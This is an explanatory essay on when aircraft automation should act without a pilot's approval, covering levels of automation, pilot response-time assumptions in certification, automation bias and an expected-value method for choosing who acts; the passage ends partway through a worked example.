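# When aircraft automation should act without waiting for the pilot

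## How pilots and automation share the authority to act

Aircraft automation is equipment that does all or part of a task that a pilot used to do. The US National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a review for air traffic control that draws mostly on cockpit research, uses nearly the same definition. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the American aviation regulator's design standard, adds that the device does the task independently. On an ordinary flight, pilots divide the work with the automation as they prefer, often steering the take-off by hand and letting the automation fly the cruise. In an emergency, the question is whether the pilot or the automation has authority, meaning the right and the physical power to decide what the aircraft does.

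A fighter pilot who passes out in a steep dive cannot approve a pull-up and will die unless the aircraft pulls up by itself, as some fighters now do. But automatic action can also cause a crash. In October 2018, software on a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air responded to a false reading from one sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, until the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people aboard. Aircraft should therefore need a pilot's approval for some actions, to reduce the risk of accidents like Lion Air's, but not for a pull-up that would save an unconscious pilot.

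### Some flight-control vocabulary

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. This angle is measured from the oncoming air rather than the horizon, so an aircraft that is sinking with its nose level can have a high angle of attack. Increasing the angle adds lift up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and lift drops. This is a stall, and it has nothing to do with the engine stopping. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, which loses some height. A system that protects against stalls therefore pushes the nose down when it measures a high angle of attack, but this is dangerous if the high reading comes from a broken sensor.

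Pilots steer by moving hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. In older aircraft, cables or hydraulic lines link the pilot's controls to those surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send an electrical signal to a computer, which calculates how far to move each surface. Designers can program the computer to limit the pilot's commands. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a guide Billings (1991) wrote for NASA when such aircraft were new, describes how their software kept pilots inside a preset flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely.

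An autopilot, by contrast, holds a heading or altitude, or follows a route, that the pilot has set, and it moves the controls for as long as it stays engaged. The National Research Council counts autopilots as automation but not fly-by-wire, because people stop thinking of a machine as automation once it has permanently taken over a function, as with a car's starter motor. This distinction is slightly odd here, since a fly-by-wire computer that limits the pilot's commands can have more authority over the aircraft than an autopilot that the pilot can disconnect with a button.

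The Council's distinction between autonomy and authority, which comes from the researchers Sarter and Woods, is more useful. Autonomy is how much a system does without further instruction after the pilot has switched it on. Authority, in their narrower sense, is the power to do things that the pilot cannot override. An autopilot on a long cruise has a lot of autonomy but little authority. The envelope protection on the Airbus A320 has a lot of authority, because the crew can override it only by turning off certain flight-control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, by contrast, the crew can push past the limits.

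A system's authority is also limited mechanically by how far it can move a control. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines 747 that lost an engine near California in February 1985. The autopilot countered the resulting roll to the right by turning the wheel steadily left. The pilot had his hands off the wheel while he looked for the cause, and did not notice it turning. When the autopilot reached its limit, the right wing dropped and the aircraft dived. The pilot regained control at 9,500 feet.

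### From sensor to manoeuvre

When an engine fails during the take-off run, a sensor measures something abnormal, and software compares the reading with a threshold and classes it as a failure. A light or a sound alerts the crew. A pilot notices the alert, recognises what it means, decides whether to stop or continue the take-off, and makes a control input. To stop, the pilot pulls back the throttles. The aircraft then responds, though a heavy aircraft takes a while to slow down.

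Before each take-off, the crew calculates a speed called V1. If an alert comes below V1, the pilot stops; from V1 onwards, the pilot continues and lands again later. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and start stopping, according to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on dividing control between people and machines.

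Designers sometimes deliberately delay an alert after the sensors have detected a problem. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may not ring until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after V1. Designers presumably judge that a bell at lift-off would do more harm than leaving the pilots unaware of the fire for a few seconds.

Now suppose that the automation could pull back the throttles itself. Without a confirmation step, the sequence runs from detection through an automatic decision to the control input, and the alert only tells the pilot what is going on. With a confirmation step, the computer selects an action and then waits for the pilot before it moves anything. The wait is longer than the press of a button. The pilot has to notice the proposal and understand the situation well enough to judge it, so most of the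 human recognition and decision time comes back into the sequence. What the computer saves is the work of finding an answer and the work of carrying it out. (A pilot can also approve without understanding, which is quicker, but then the confirmation catches no errors.)

All of this has to fit into the time budget, which is the time to the hazard minus the time needed for detection and the recovery manoeuvre. A confirmation step that there is time for when a fuel pump fails in the cruise may take too long near the ground.

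### Ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who operate undersea vehicles from a distance, and ranked the ways in which a human and a computer can divide a decision. In the shorter form that Sheridan later used, the scale runs roughly as follows:

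1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
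9. It acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most in an emergency, and they differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. At level 5 the aircraft doesn't act. At level 6 it acts once the pilot's time to veto the action runs out, and at level 7 it acts before telling the pilot. An unconscious pilot can therefore survive at level 6 or 7 but not at level 5. However, a pilot at level 6 who is busy with something else in effect approves an action without looking at it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the aircraft reports its actions to the pilot.

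Level numbers need care because they differ between versions of the scale. Sheridan and Nadler's version has eight levels, with approval at 4, the timed veto at 5, and acting and then informing at 6. Level 5 therefore means that the automation acts unless it is vetoed in time, but in another version that Sheridan also co-authored, level 5 means that it waits for approval.

A single system can also operate at different levels of automation. Inagaki cites the US Navy's Aegis system, which has a mode that automates every step of firing a weapon except pressing the fire button, which an operator must do. In another mode, the ship defends itself without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to act.

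Inagaki sees the important boundary as the one between levels 5 and 6. The human has the final word up to level 5, but designs at level 6 and above break the principle of human-centred automation that the human operator always keeps final authority. He does not think this principle settles the matter, though. He quotes William Rouse's 1988 argument that people need help most when they are most overloaded, which is when they have the least attention to spare for requesting or supervising it.

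The laboratory results he reviews give this some support. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that when the workload changed abruptly, letting people switch on the automation themselves could work less well than letting the computer do it. In their 1993 experiment, tired people were less likely to switch it on when they should have. Other experiments in the same review favoured leaving the choice to the human.

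Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam-generator tube in a nuclear reactor at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. A reactor procedure is only a loose guide to a cockpit, but the result suggests that the best level depends on what the designer wants to minimise.

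Some researchers object to the scale more broadly. Shneiderman (2020) rejects its single line from human control to computer control and argues for measuring human control and automation separately, so that a design can aim for high levels of both. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the evidence that models of this type predict how operators behave in complex real systems. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents and other failures and concluded that no level guarantees safety. The scale seems safest to use for naming arrangements, because it gives weak grounds for predicting how well any of them will work.

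### Automatic detection, manual action

A single number also can't show that automation does only part of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. The stages fit the take-off example fairly well. Sensing is acquisition, detection is analysis, and the control input is implementation.

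Cockpit warning systems automate some stages of a task but leave the action to the pilot. The enhanced ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position, height and flight path with a stored map of terrain and airports, and warns the crew of a conflict ahead. It gathers and analyses information with a high degree of automation, but it cannot pull the aircraft up. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, also selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, which the pilot should begin within 5 seconds. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because it has no mechanism for flying the manoeuvre itself, and a pilot who is sure that the advice is wrong may disregard it.

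Designers have a good reason to stop partway, because mistakes are more serious at some stages than at others. A false warning takes up the crew's attention and may lead to a needless climb, but a false manoeuvre moves the aircraft before anyone has checked it. Warnings alone have also achieved a lot. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground declined sharply after airlines began fitting ground proximity warnings in 1975. This record means that designers can get much of the benefit before giving a machine any power over the controls, though it doesn't prove that an automatic pull-up would have been worse.

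Pilots flying manually can miss a step even when they respond to a warning immediately, as happened when a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots applied maximum thrust as soon as the ground proximity warning sounded, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier, which are panels that add drag for a descent. Inagaki believes that automatic retraction would have prevented the crash. He argues that pilots hardly ever need maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so when both are in use, the automation could follow the pilot's latest intention. This would be a much smaller automatic action than taking over the climb.

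### Management by consent and by exception

Billings arranged the possible relations between pilot and machine along a continuum from direct control to management, and returned to the subject in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996). Two of his terms have become standard. Under management by consent, the automation may prepare an action but carries it out only after the pilot agrees, as when a computer proposes a new route and the pilot presses a button to accept it. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the pilot objects. For example, an autopilot levels off at the altitude the pilot selected ten minutes earlier, without waiting for the pilot to confirm it.

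Management by consent corresponds to level 5. Management by exception is a looser term. It covers the timed veto of level 6, but people also use it for systems that act without advance notice and rely on the pilot to step in once something looks wrong.

Requiring a pilot's consent protects the aircraft only as far as the pilot can judge what the automation proposes. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation implemented the instruction inappropriately, an error one would hope the pilot's review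 would catch.

### Confirmation, veto and override

Designers who promise to keep the pilot in control may mean confirmation, a veto or an override, which give the pilot different powers. Suppose an airliner loses cabin pressure and its automation can begin a descent to breathable air. With confirmation, the automation proposes the descent, and the aircraft stays at altitude until the pilot approves. With a veto, the automation announces that it will descend in, say, 15 seconds, and the pilot can cancel the descent before it starts. With only an override, the descent starts at once, and the pilot can then disconnect or overpower the system.

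If lack of oxygen has already disabled the crew, a system that requires their confirmation leaves them at altitude, while one that gives them only a veto or an override descends. If the pressure sensor is faulty and the crew are alert, requiring confirmation prevents the unwanted descent. A veto also prevents it if somebody notices the countdown. An override comes too late to prevent it but may limit the damage.

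The ten-level scale includes confirmation and the timed veto but not override. The National Research Council interprets level 7 as giving the operator no influence over the decision, but aircraft at that level may differ in how easily the pilot can reverse the action. In one, the pilot may be able to reverse it a second later by pulling on the controls, while in another the pilot may have to find the right switch first. Inagaki puts the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on combat aircraft at level 6 because it warns the pilot first and does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard. This veto is unusual because the pilot prevents the automatic manoeuvre by flying it manually.

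Overriding automation also takes longer than the physical act alone. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, points out that when automation fails, the operator must detect the failure and understand its implications before acting, often with little time left. One of her examples is the crash of an Airbus A300 (which she calls an A320) at Nagoya, Japan. The pilots had inadvertently selected the go-around mode, which trims the aircraft to climb away from the runway. Believing that they had disengaged it, they pushed forward on the controls to continue the landing, but the system was still on, and the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled.

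## What a pilot's confirmation costs in time and what errors it catches

Requiring a pilot's confirmation delays every action the automation proposes, including the correct ones, but it also gives the pilot a chance to stop the wrong ones. Whether this makes the aircraft safer depends on how long the pilot takes and how often the pilot can tell a wrong proposal from a right one.

### The time budget

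The time left for a human decision is:

time budget = time to the hazard − time to detect it − time for the recovery manoeuvre

Suppose an aircraft is 8 seconds from hitting a ridge. The sensors and software need 1 second to detect the ridge, and the pull-up takes 4 seconds. That leaves 3 seconds for the pilot to notice the proposed pull-up, judge it and approve it. If the ridge were only 5 seconds away, no time would be left, and any pilot would approve too late. In the 8-second case, automation that needs no approval could use some of the 3 seconds to take more readings before it acts.

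Comparing the 3 seconds with the average pilot's response time hides the slow responses. Suppose that half of all pilots respond within 2 seconds and 95% within 6 seconds, and that their times follow a lognormal curve, whose long tail represents slow responses, such as those of confused pilots. The average is then 2.5 seconds, which is under the 3-second limit, but 27% of pilots respond too late.

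The chance of a late response under this curve is 1 − Φ(ln(budget ÷ median) ÷ σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ measures the spread, which is 0.67 here. The table also shows what happens if surprise doubles every pilot's response time. All these figures are invented to show the method.

| Time budget | Late responses, median 2 seconds | Late responses, median 4 seconds |
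|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 85% | 98% |
| 3 seconds | 27% | 67% |
| 6 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 9% |

When 10 seconds are available, waiting for an alert pilot to confirm has almost no drawback, but when only 1 second is available, the confirmation nearly always comes too late. Between these extremes, whether it comes in time depends heavily on how surprised the pilot is. The time needed for the manoeuvre can also grow while the pilot decides. An aircraft in a dive gains speed, so a pull-up that would take 4 seconds now may take longer if it starts 3 seconds later.

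### Adding up the other delays

Real emergencies involve more delays than the ridge example does. In *Response Timing*, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw examined these delays for a group drafting a rule on low-airspeed alerts. The background was the crash of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that sank below its approach path and hit a seawall at San Francisco in July 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the low-airspeed warning came about 11 seconds before impact, too late to help.

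Haworth and colleagues count four delays. The alerting system takes time to generate the alert, from less than a second to many seconds if other alerts are active. The crew then has to recognise the alert and complete every step of the recovery procedure. The engines, flaps and landing gear take time to respond, and the aircraft takes time to speed up and climb. The sum of the four is a rough total, but many of them overlap in practice. For example, the engines can speed up while the crew retracts the flaps.

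Automatic action removes only the crew's share of this delay. Haworth and colleagues cite a propulsion expert who thinks large engines could take more than 30 seconds to speed up. That seems to be an extreme case, but if the Asiana 777's engines had taken nearly that long, automation that added thrust at the warning would have failed too. An earlier alert would have helped both the crew and the automation. Haworth and colleagues suggest warning the crew about an unstable approach before the speed gets low, but some of these warnings will reach crews who were about to correct the approach anyway.

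They also recommend a method by Kourdali and Sherry of George Mason University for checking whether crews have enough time. For each flight, the analyst takes the time available to complete a procedure (the available operational time window) and subtracts the time the crew spent on it. The result is the procedure buffer time, which is negative if the crew finished too late. Modern airliners record enough data for an airline to do this for many flights, so the analyst can see how much both the windows and the crews' times vary.

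Variation in the window and in the crew's time both affect how often crews run out of time. Suppose that windows average 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, and that crews take an average of 14 seconds to complete the procedure, with a standard deviation of 3. The average buffer is then 6 seconds. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the buffer is √(4² + 3²) = 5 seconds, and the crew runs out of time on about 12% of flights. The share would be higher if the shortest windows came on the flights where the crew had the most to do, which seems likely.

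Haworth and colleagues therefore want designers to allow for the 95th percentile of measured response times. They also want designers to measure crews of two or more people, because a crew may respond at a different speed from a single pilot. The 95th percentile is a much better standard than the average, but the slowest 5% of crews would still respond too late. It also doesn't account for crews who respond incorrectly, because the researchers exclude those responses when they calculate the minimum time. If 10% of crews respond incorrectly and 5% of the rest respond late, 14.5% of crews fail to recover, so a designer needs to know the error rate as well as the response times.

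### The response times that certification assumes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly uses fixed times for the pilot's response when it advises manufacturers on how to test whether a pilot can recover from a fault. It divides the response into recognition, which ends when the pilot realises that action is needed, and reaction, which ends when the pilot starts to act.

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on approving autopilots, deals with sudden failures that drive a control hard over. The recognition time should normally be at least 1 second, and a manufacturer who wants to assume less has to justify it. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the test pilot waits another 3 seconds before starting the recovery. While manoeuvring or on approach, the test pilot waits 1 second, because a pilot in those phases is presumably paying close attention. Below about 80 feet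 on landing, the FAA lets the manufacturer assume that the pilot reacts on recognition with no delay at all. (The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) is the amended version, which is still active.)

The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) gives similar guidance for flight controls. The total delay is the time needed to recognize the problem, react and operate any disconnect switch. Recognition again takes at least 1 second. Reaction takes 3 seconds in automatic flight above 1,000 feet, and 1 second on the ground, near the ground or in manual flight. That 1 second becomes 3 if one pilot has to hand control to the other.

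These assumptions fit the ridge example only in some phases of flight. With 3 seconds available, a pilot who needs 1 second to recognise the problem and 1 second to react has a second to spare, but a pilot in the cruise, who needs 1 second to recognise it and 3 to react, is too late. Both figures were designed for tests in which pilots recover from a fault themselves, whereas a pilot who confirms a proposal can leave the manoeuvre to the automation but has to decide whether the proposal is right. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how long confirmation takes, and a closer guide to how long an override takes.

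Recognition time also covers the period before a pilot could be expected to see a need for action, which may last until long after the fault began. The FAA accepts that in cruise a slow sideways drift may go unnoticed for a significant period unless a bank-angle alert sounds. For most faults, it also tells manufacturers not to count a moving control wheel as enough for recognition. Pilots can miss this movement, as the China Airlines pilot did in 1985 when the autopilot steadily turned his wheel.

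The FAA concedes that no pilot could respond to some faults in time. Manufacturers normally have to show that an aircraft can land safely if a control jams. They can exclude jams that occur immediately before touchdown if they have minimised the risk as far as practical, because the delay in starting a recovery may use up all the time left.

The assumed times date back to at least 1965, when the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* used 3 seconds for climb, cruise and descent and 1 second for low approaches. The FAA based them on the operating procedures of the day, which required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. Haworth and colleagues suspect that some fixed times come from an era when pilots mostly flew by hand, and they ask regulators and industry to justify them. Their request is fair because autopilots now fly more than 90% of the time, according to operational data they cite,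 and a pilot who watches a reliable autopilot for hours may recognise a fault more slowly than one who is holding the controls.

### How long surprised pilots take

The 737 MAX crashes made these assumptions controversial. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, covers the panel's criticisms in detail.

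The panel mainly objected that manufacturers seemed to have turned test instructions into a design assumption, expecting an airline pilot to respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. This was also relevant to Boeing's assumptions about the 737 MAX. The FAA wrote the times, 1 second for recognition and up to 3 seconds for reaction, to keep test pilots from recovering unrealistically fast. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, but an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times.

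Measured times are often much longer. GAMA lists several FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In simulator research on autopilot failures in a light aircraft, some pilots' responses made things worse and could lead to a large loss of height or damage to the airframe. General aviation pilots often fly alone and have less training than airline crews, so their times may overstate the problem for airliners. However, the panel also cited a 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams, in which active airline pilots took substantially longer than the FAA's figures to recognise and react to an event, even when they expected it.

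In another experiment, 16 test pilots and airline pilots flew abnormal scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the test pilots took an average of 23.4 seconds to react and the airline pilots took 42.6 seconds. These averages suggest that the 4-second assumption is a bad one for faults that need diagnosis, and that a test pilot's time may need to be nearly doubled to represent an airline pilot's. The sample is small, though, and the results don't disprove the assumption for simpler faults, such as a control suddenly moving to its limit, where the pilot doesn't first have to work out which instruments to trust.

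Researchers distinguish startle from surprise, and both can slow a pilot. Startle is the brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud bang. Surprise happens when events don't match what the pilot expected, and it lasts until the pilot finds an explanation that fits. A quiet fault can surprise a pilot without any startle. Surprise is probably the bigger problem for confirmation, because a pilot who doesn't yet understand what is happening can't reliably judge what the automation proposes. The NTSB concluded after the Asiana crash that crews facing a sudden, abnormal event are more likely to respond late or inappropriately.

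One fault can also set off several alerts, some of which may conflict. The pilot must then work out which alert matters before considering any proposal, and this leaves less time to respond. A manufacturer that tests each alert separately will miss this delay, which is one reason GAMA recommends testing crew responses with the other cockpit systems included.

### Realistic response times in American law

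Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(b) bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts. The rule covers airliners certified for 30 or more passengers and their cargo versions.

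The ban begins the day after the FAA issues certain regulations. Section 119(c) also orders an expert review of the assumptions about pilots, then requires the FAA to issue whatever regulations it considers necessary to carry out the review's recommendations. Under this wording, the ban's start depends partly on the FAA's own judgment, which is a weakness in a law that Congress passed because of doubts about the FAA's assumptions.

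Section 115 of the act requires the FAA to write rules that make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner. Section 128 requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

The act doesn't specify how to measure a realistic response time. In 2023, GAMA proposed that the industry develop a method that uses representative pilots in a representative environment and includes the effect of surprise. Manufacturers could start from the standard times, but they would have to check them for the particular failure and feed the results back into the design. As a manufacturers' group, GAMA predictably wants the industry to write the method and regulators to refer to it afterwards. Still, it accepts the panel's central criticism, and checking each failure separately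 would be better than using 4 seconds for all of them.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) considers airline and other operational pilots the closest match to the people who will eventually fly the aircraft. It advises manufacturers to choose test participants who vary in experience, previous aircraft, language and physical size, and to involve them early, while the design is still cheap to change. The advice is voluntary, and GAMA acknowledges that a representative group is expensive and difficult to assemble.

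Even if the manufacturer chooses the right airline pilots, they will expect something to go wrong, because they know they are in the simulator to help test a new warning system. To measure surprise, the manufacturer would have to hide the fault in what appears to be a test of something else, and could probably do this only once or twice with each pilot before they started to expect it. Measuring the 95th percentile of surprised pilots' response times would therefore require many pilots and be expensive.

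### Approving what the automation proposes

A few late responses might be acceptable if confirmation caught most of the automation's mistakes. The automation can propose a response to a hazard that does not exist, or a bad response to a real one. To catch either mistake, the pilot has to look for a reason to refuse.

Pilots often confirm what the automation proposes without checking it carefully enough. People who use reliable automation tend to accept its output instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. This bias can lead a pilot to do nothing because no alert has sounded, or to follow a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. Confirmation can't catch the first error, because the automation has proposed nothing to confirm. It is supposed to catch the second, but automation bias makes the pilot more likely to approve the wrong instruction.

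In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Boeing 757 pilots often let unsuitable actions go ahead. They were not dealing with an emergency, and pilots may behave differently in one. A frightened pilot might approve a proposal even more readily, or might ignore it and fly by hand. But it would be odd for a designer to assume that pilots check proposals more carefully in an emergency than in an ordinary descent.

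Automation bias can be reasonable. If a warning has been right on 99 of the last 100 occasions, a pilot with 3 seconds to decide is usually right to accept it. But the designer added the confirmation step so that the pilot would catch the rare false warning, and after so many correct ones the pilot has learned not to expect it.

### When pilots correct the automation

Pilots nevertheless correct automation regularly, though their corrections get less attention than their mistakes. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk at a flight-test safety conference, Joslin partly blames safety databases. The usual systems for classifying incidents have many categories for pilot error but no standard way to record a pilot's success. Investigators can describe a success in a free-text comment, but comments are hard to count or compare. The databases are therefore a one-sided record for anyone using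 them to decide how much authority pilots should have.

Joslin, a former FAA chief scientist, proposes a numerical scale for pilot interventions. The user scores each intervention by answering yes-or-no questions, mainly about whether the pilot was preventing a normal, an abnormal or an emergency condition. Each condition has two scores, one for when the pilot followed a published procedure and one for when the pilot had to adapt one. Any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing goes to the top level, even a simple correction, and so does any intervention involving a possible collision.

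To try out the scale, Joslin searched for words related to automation and intervention in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of voluntary reports that NASA runs with the FAA. He found 139 reports, from the 1980s to 2024. After reading them, he excluded irrelevant reports and cases in which pilots had corrected their own mistakes, another pilot's or an air traffic controller's. The remaining interventions scored from 1 to 5 and were split fairly evenly between normal and emergency conditions.

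In a case that scored 5, the guidance on the pilot's display showed the aircraft on course, but it would have missed the runway if the pilot had not stepped in. A case in which the pilot stopped the aircraft from exceeding a speed limit away from the airport scored 3. Another scored only 1 because the pilot stepped in to correct a speed of 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the American limit is 250.

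These reports show that pilots catch a range of automation failures, some of them dangerous, but not how often, because nobody knows how many failures pilots missed or how many corrections they never reported. NASA does not verify the reports' accuracy, and a pilot has some reason to describe an intervention favourably. Joslin used the reports in place of flight-test records, which he could not obtain, and accepts that more rigorous research would need a larger data set.

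The reports are also better evidence about override than about confirmation. Joslin defines an intervention partly as interrupting an automated task, so the pilots in these cases were often stopping something that had already begun. A pilot who sees the aircraft heading away from the runway has evidence that was not available before the automation went wrong. The same pilot might have seen nothing wrong with the guidance if asked to approve it a minute earlier.

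Joslin argues more broadly for keeping pilots involved, citing two emergencies. In one, an airliner lost engine power after hitting geese, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River with no deaths. In the other, an airliner lost all of its hydraulics, and the crew steered it to Sioux City using different thrust on each side. More than half of the people aboard survived. Neither crew had a procedure written for what had happened, and Joslin doubts that automation could have handled an event it had not yet been prepared for. The argument is persuasive for emergencies that leave time to improvise, but much weaker for the ridge 8 seconds ahead, where the response is simple and well known and the pilot has almost no time to devise another.

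### When the pilot's evidence is independent

The pilot who noticed that the aircraft would miss the runway presumably did so by looking outside, or at an instrument that did not share the fault. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, helps to explain why this matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hazard is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hazard is not. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the hazard is real.

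In the ridge example, suppose that half of the automation's proposals to pull up are false because its stored map or its position is wrong. When a proposal appears, the odds that the ridge is real are 1 to 1, or 50%. The pilot glances at the terrain display and sees a ridge ahead. If the display uses the same map and position as the automation, it will show a ridge whether or not one is there. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%, although the pilot may well feel more confident.

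Now suppose the pilot looks out of the window in the evening light. The pilot sees a ridge 90% of the time when one is there, and mistakes a cloud for a ridge 10% of the time when there is none. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so seeing a ridge raises the probability that it is real from 50% to 90%. Seeing nothing lowers it to 10%. In thick cloud the view would be useless, and the pilot would have to rely on the display.

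The next table adds the late responses from the start of this section. It assumes 100 proposals with a real ridge and 100 without, and a pilot who approves whenever the evidence shows a ridge. The aircraft does not pull up if the approval comes late.

| Arrangement | Needless pull-ups | Real ridges with no pull-up in time |
|---|---|---|
| Automation acts without confirmation | 100 | 0 |
| Pilot checks the shared display, with ample time | 100 | 0 |
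| Pilot checks the shared display, 27% late | 73 | 27 |
| Pilot looks outside, with ample time | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot looks outside, 27% late | 7 | 34 |
| Pilot looks outside, 67% late | 3 | 70 |

With the shared display, confirmation doesn't help even when there is ample time, and it does harm when time is short. The late pilots prevent 27 needless pull-ups only because they are late, and they miss 27 real ridges for the same reason. A random delay in the software would have the same effect. With a clear view and ample time, confirmation prevents 90 needless pull-ups and misses 10 ridges. Because each missed ridge is probably a crash, confirmation is worthwhile here if a needless pull-up is dangerous, but does far more harm than good if a needless pull-up causes only minor disruption.

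Looking outside also takes time, so a pilot who makes a proper check will be late more often than one who approves immediately. The table doesn't show this difference because it uses the same late rates for both. A designer can reduce the delay by putting the independent evidence next to the proposal, since a pilot who has to search for it may not be able to check it and still respond in time.

The pilot's own knowledge is also evidence. A pilot deliberately flying along a valley in clear weather has good reason to expect a warning about the valley walls, and the automation may have no access to that reason. This is perhaps the best case for asking the pilot, because pilots can recall their own plans very quickly.

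A second instrument is less helpful than it looks if the same fault can affect both. Suppose the pilot compares the proposal with a second terrain system, which detects 90% of real ridges and normally shows a ridge in only 10% of false proposals. Suppose also that half of the false proposals come from an out-of-date map that the airline has loaded into both systems, and that in those cases the second system always shows a ridge too. It then confirms 55% of all false proposals (half of 100% plus half of 10%), and the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6. When both systems show a ridge, the probability that it is real is only 62%, and a pilot who trusts their agreement would approve 55 of the 100 needless pull-ups.

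## How to calculate whether the pilot or the automation should act

To decide who should act in the ridge example, the designer has to weigh the numbers of needless pull-ups and missed ridges by how often each kind of error can happen and how much harm it does.

### The expected-value criterion

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected-value decision theory to choose between the human and the automation. For each of them, the analyst multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Whichever has the higher total should do the task.

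The criterion uses two rates for the pilot and the same two for the automation. The hit rate, h, is the chance of acting when the hazard is real. The false-action rate, f, is the chance of acting when it isn't. A false action by the automation is called a false activation. Both rates come from signal detection theory, the standard method for measuring how well an observer tells signals from noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory applies equally to a human, a machine or the two together, and that it measures accuracy separately from bias. A pilot who pulls up at every alert has a perfect hit rate but isn't distinguishing real hazards from false alerts, so the hit rate means little without the false-action rate.

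Let p be the chance that the hazard is real on a given occasion. There are four possible outcomes:

- a hit, where the hazard is real and the pilot or automation acts, with probability p × h
- a miss, where the hazard is real and nobody acts, with probability p × (1 − h)
- a false action, where there is no hazard but the pilot or automation acts, with probability (1 − p) × f
- correct inaction, where there is no hazard and nobody acts, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − f)

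Hits and correct inaction have a value, while misses and false actions have a cost, so the total is:

expected value = p × [h × value of a hit − (1 − h) × cost of a miss] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × value of correct inaction − f × cost of a false action]

The designer works this out once with the automation's rates and once with the pilot's, then subtracts. Every term without an h or an f is the same for both and cancels. The automation is better when:

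p × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) × (h_auto − h_pilot) > (1 − p) × (value of correct inaction + cost of a false action) × (f_auto − f_pilot)

The left side is the benefit of the extra hazards the automation catches, and the right side is the harm of its extra false actions. Each sum of a value and a cost is how much better it is to respond correctly in that situation than incorrectly. For a real ridge, it is the difference between clearing it and crashing into it.

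If the automation catches more hazards than the pilot and takes fewer false actions, it is the better choice however serious each kind of error is. The designer needs the full calculation only when the automation is better on one measure and worse on the other. This is common, because a system that reacts readily to real hazards tends to react readily to false ones too.

Suppose the hazard is real on 1 occasion in 1,000 and its stakes are 1,000 units. The automation has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-action rate of 0.001. A pilot with unlimited time has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-action rate of 0.0001. These figures and the others in the worked examples below are illustrative.

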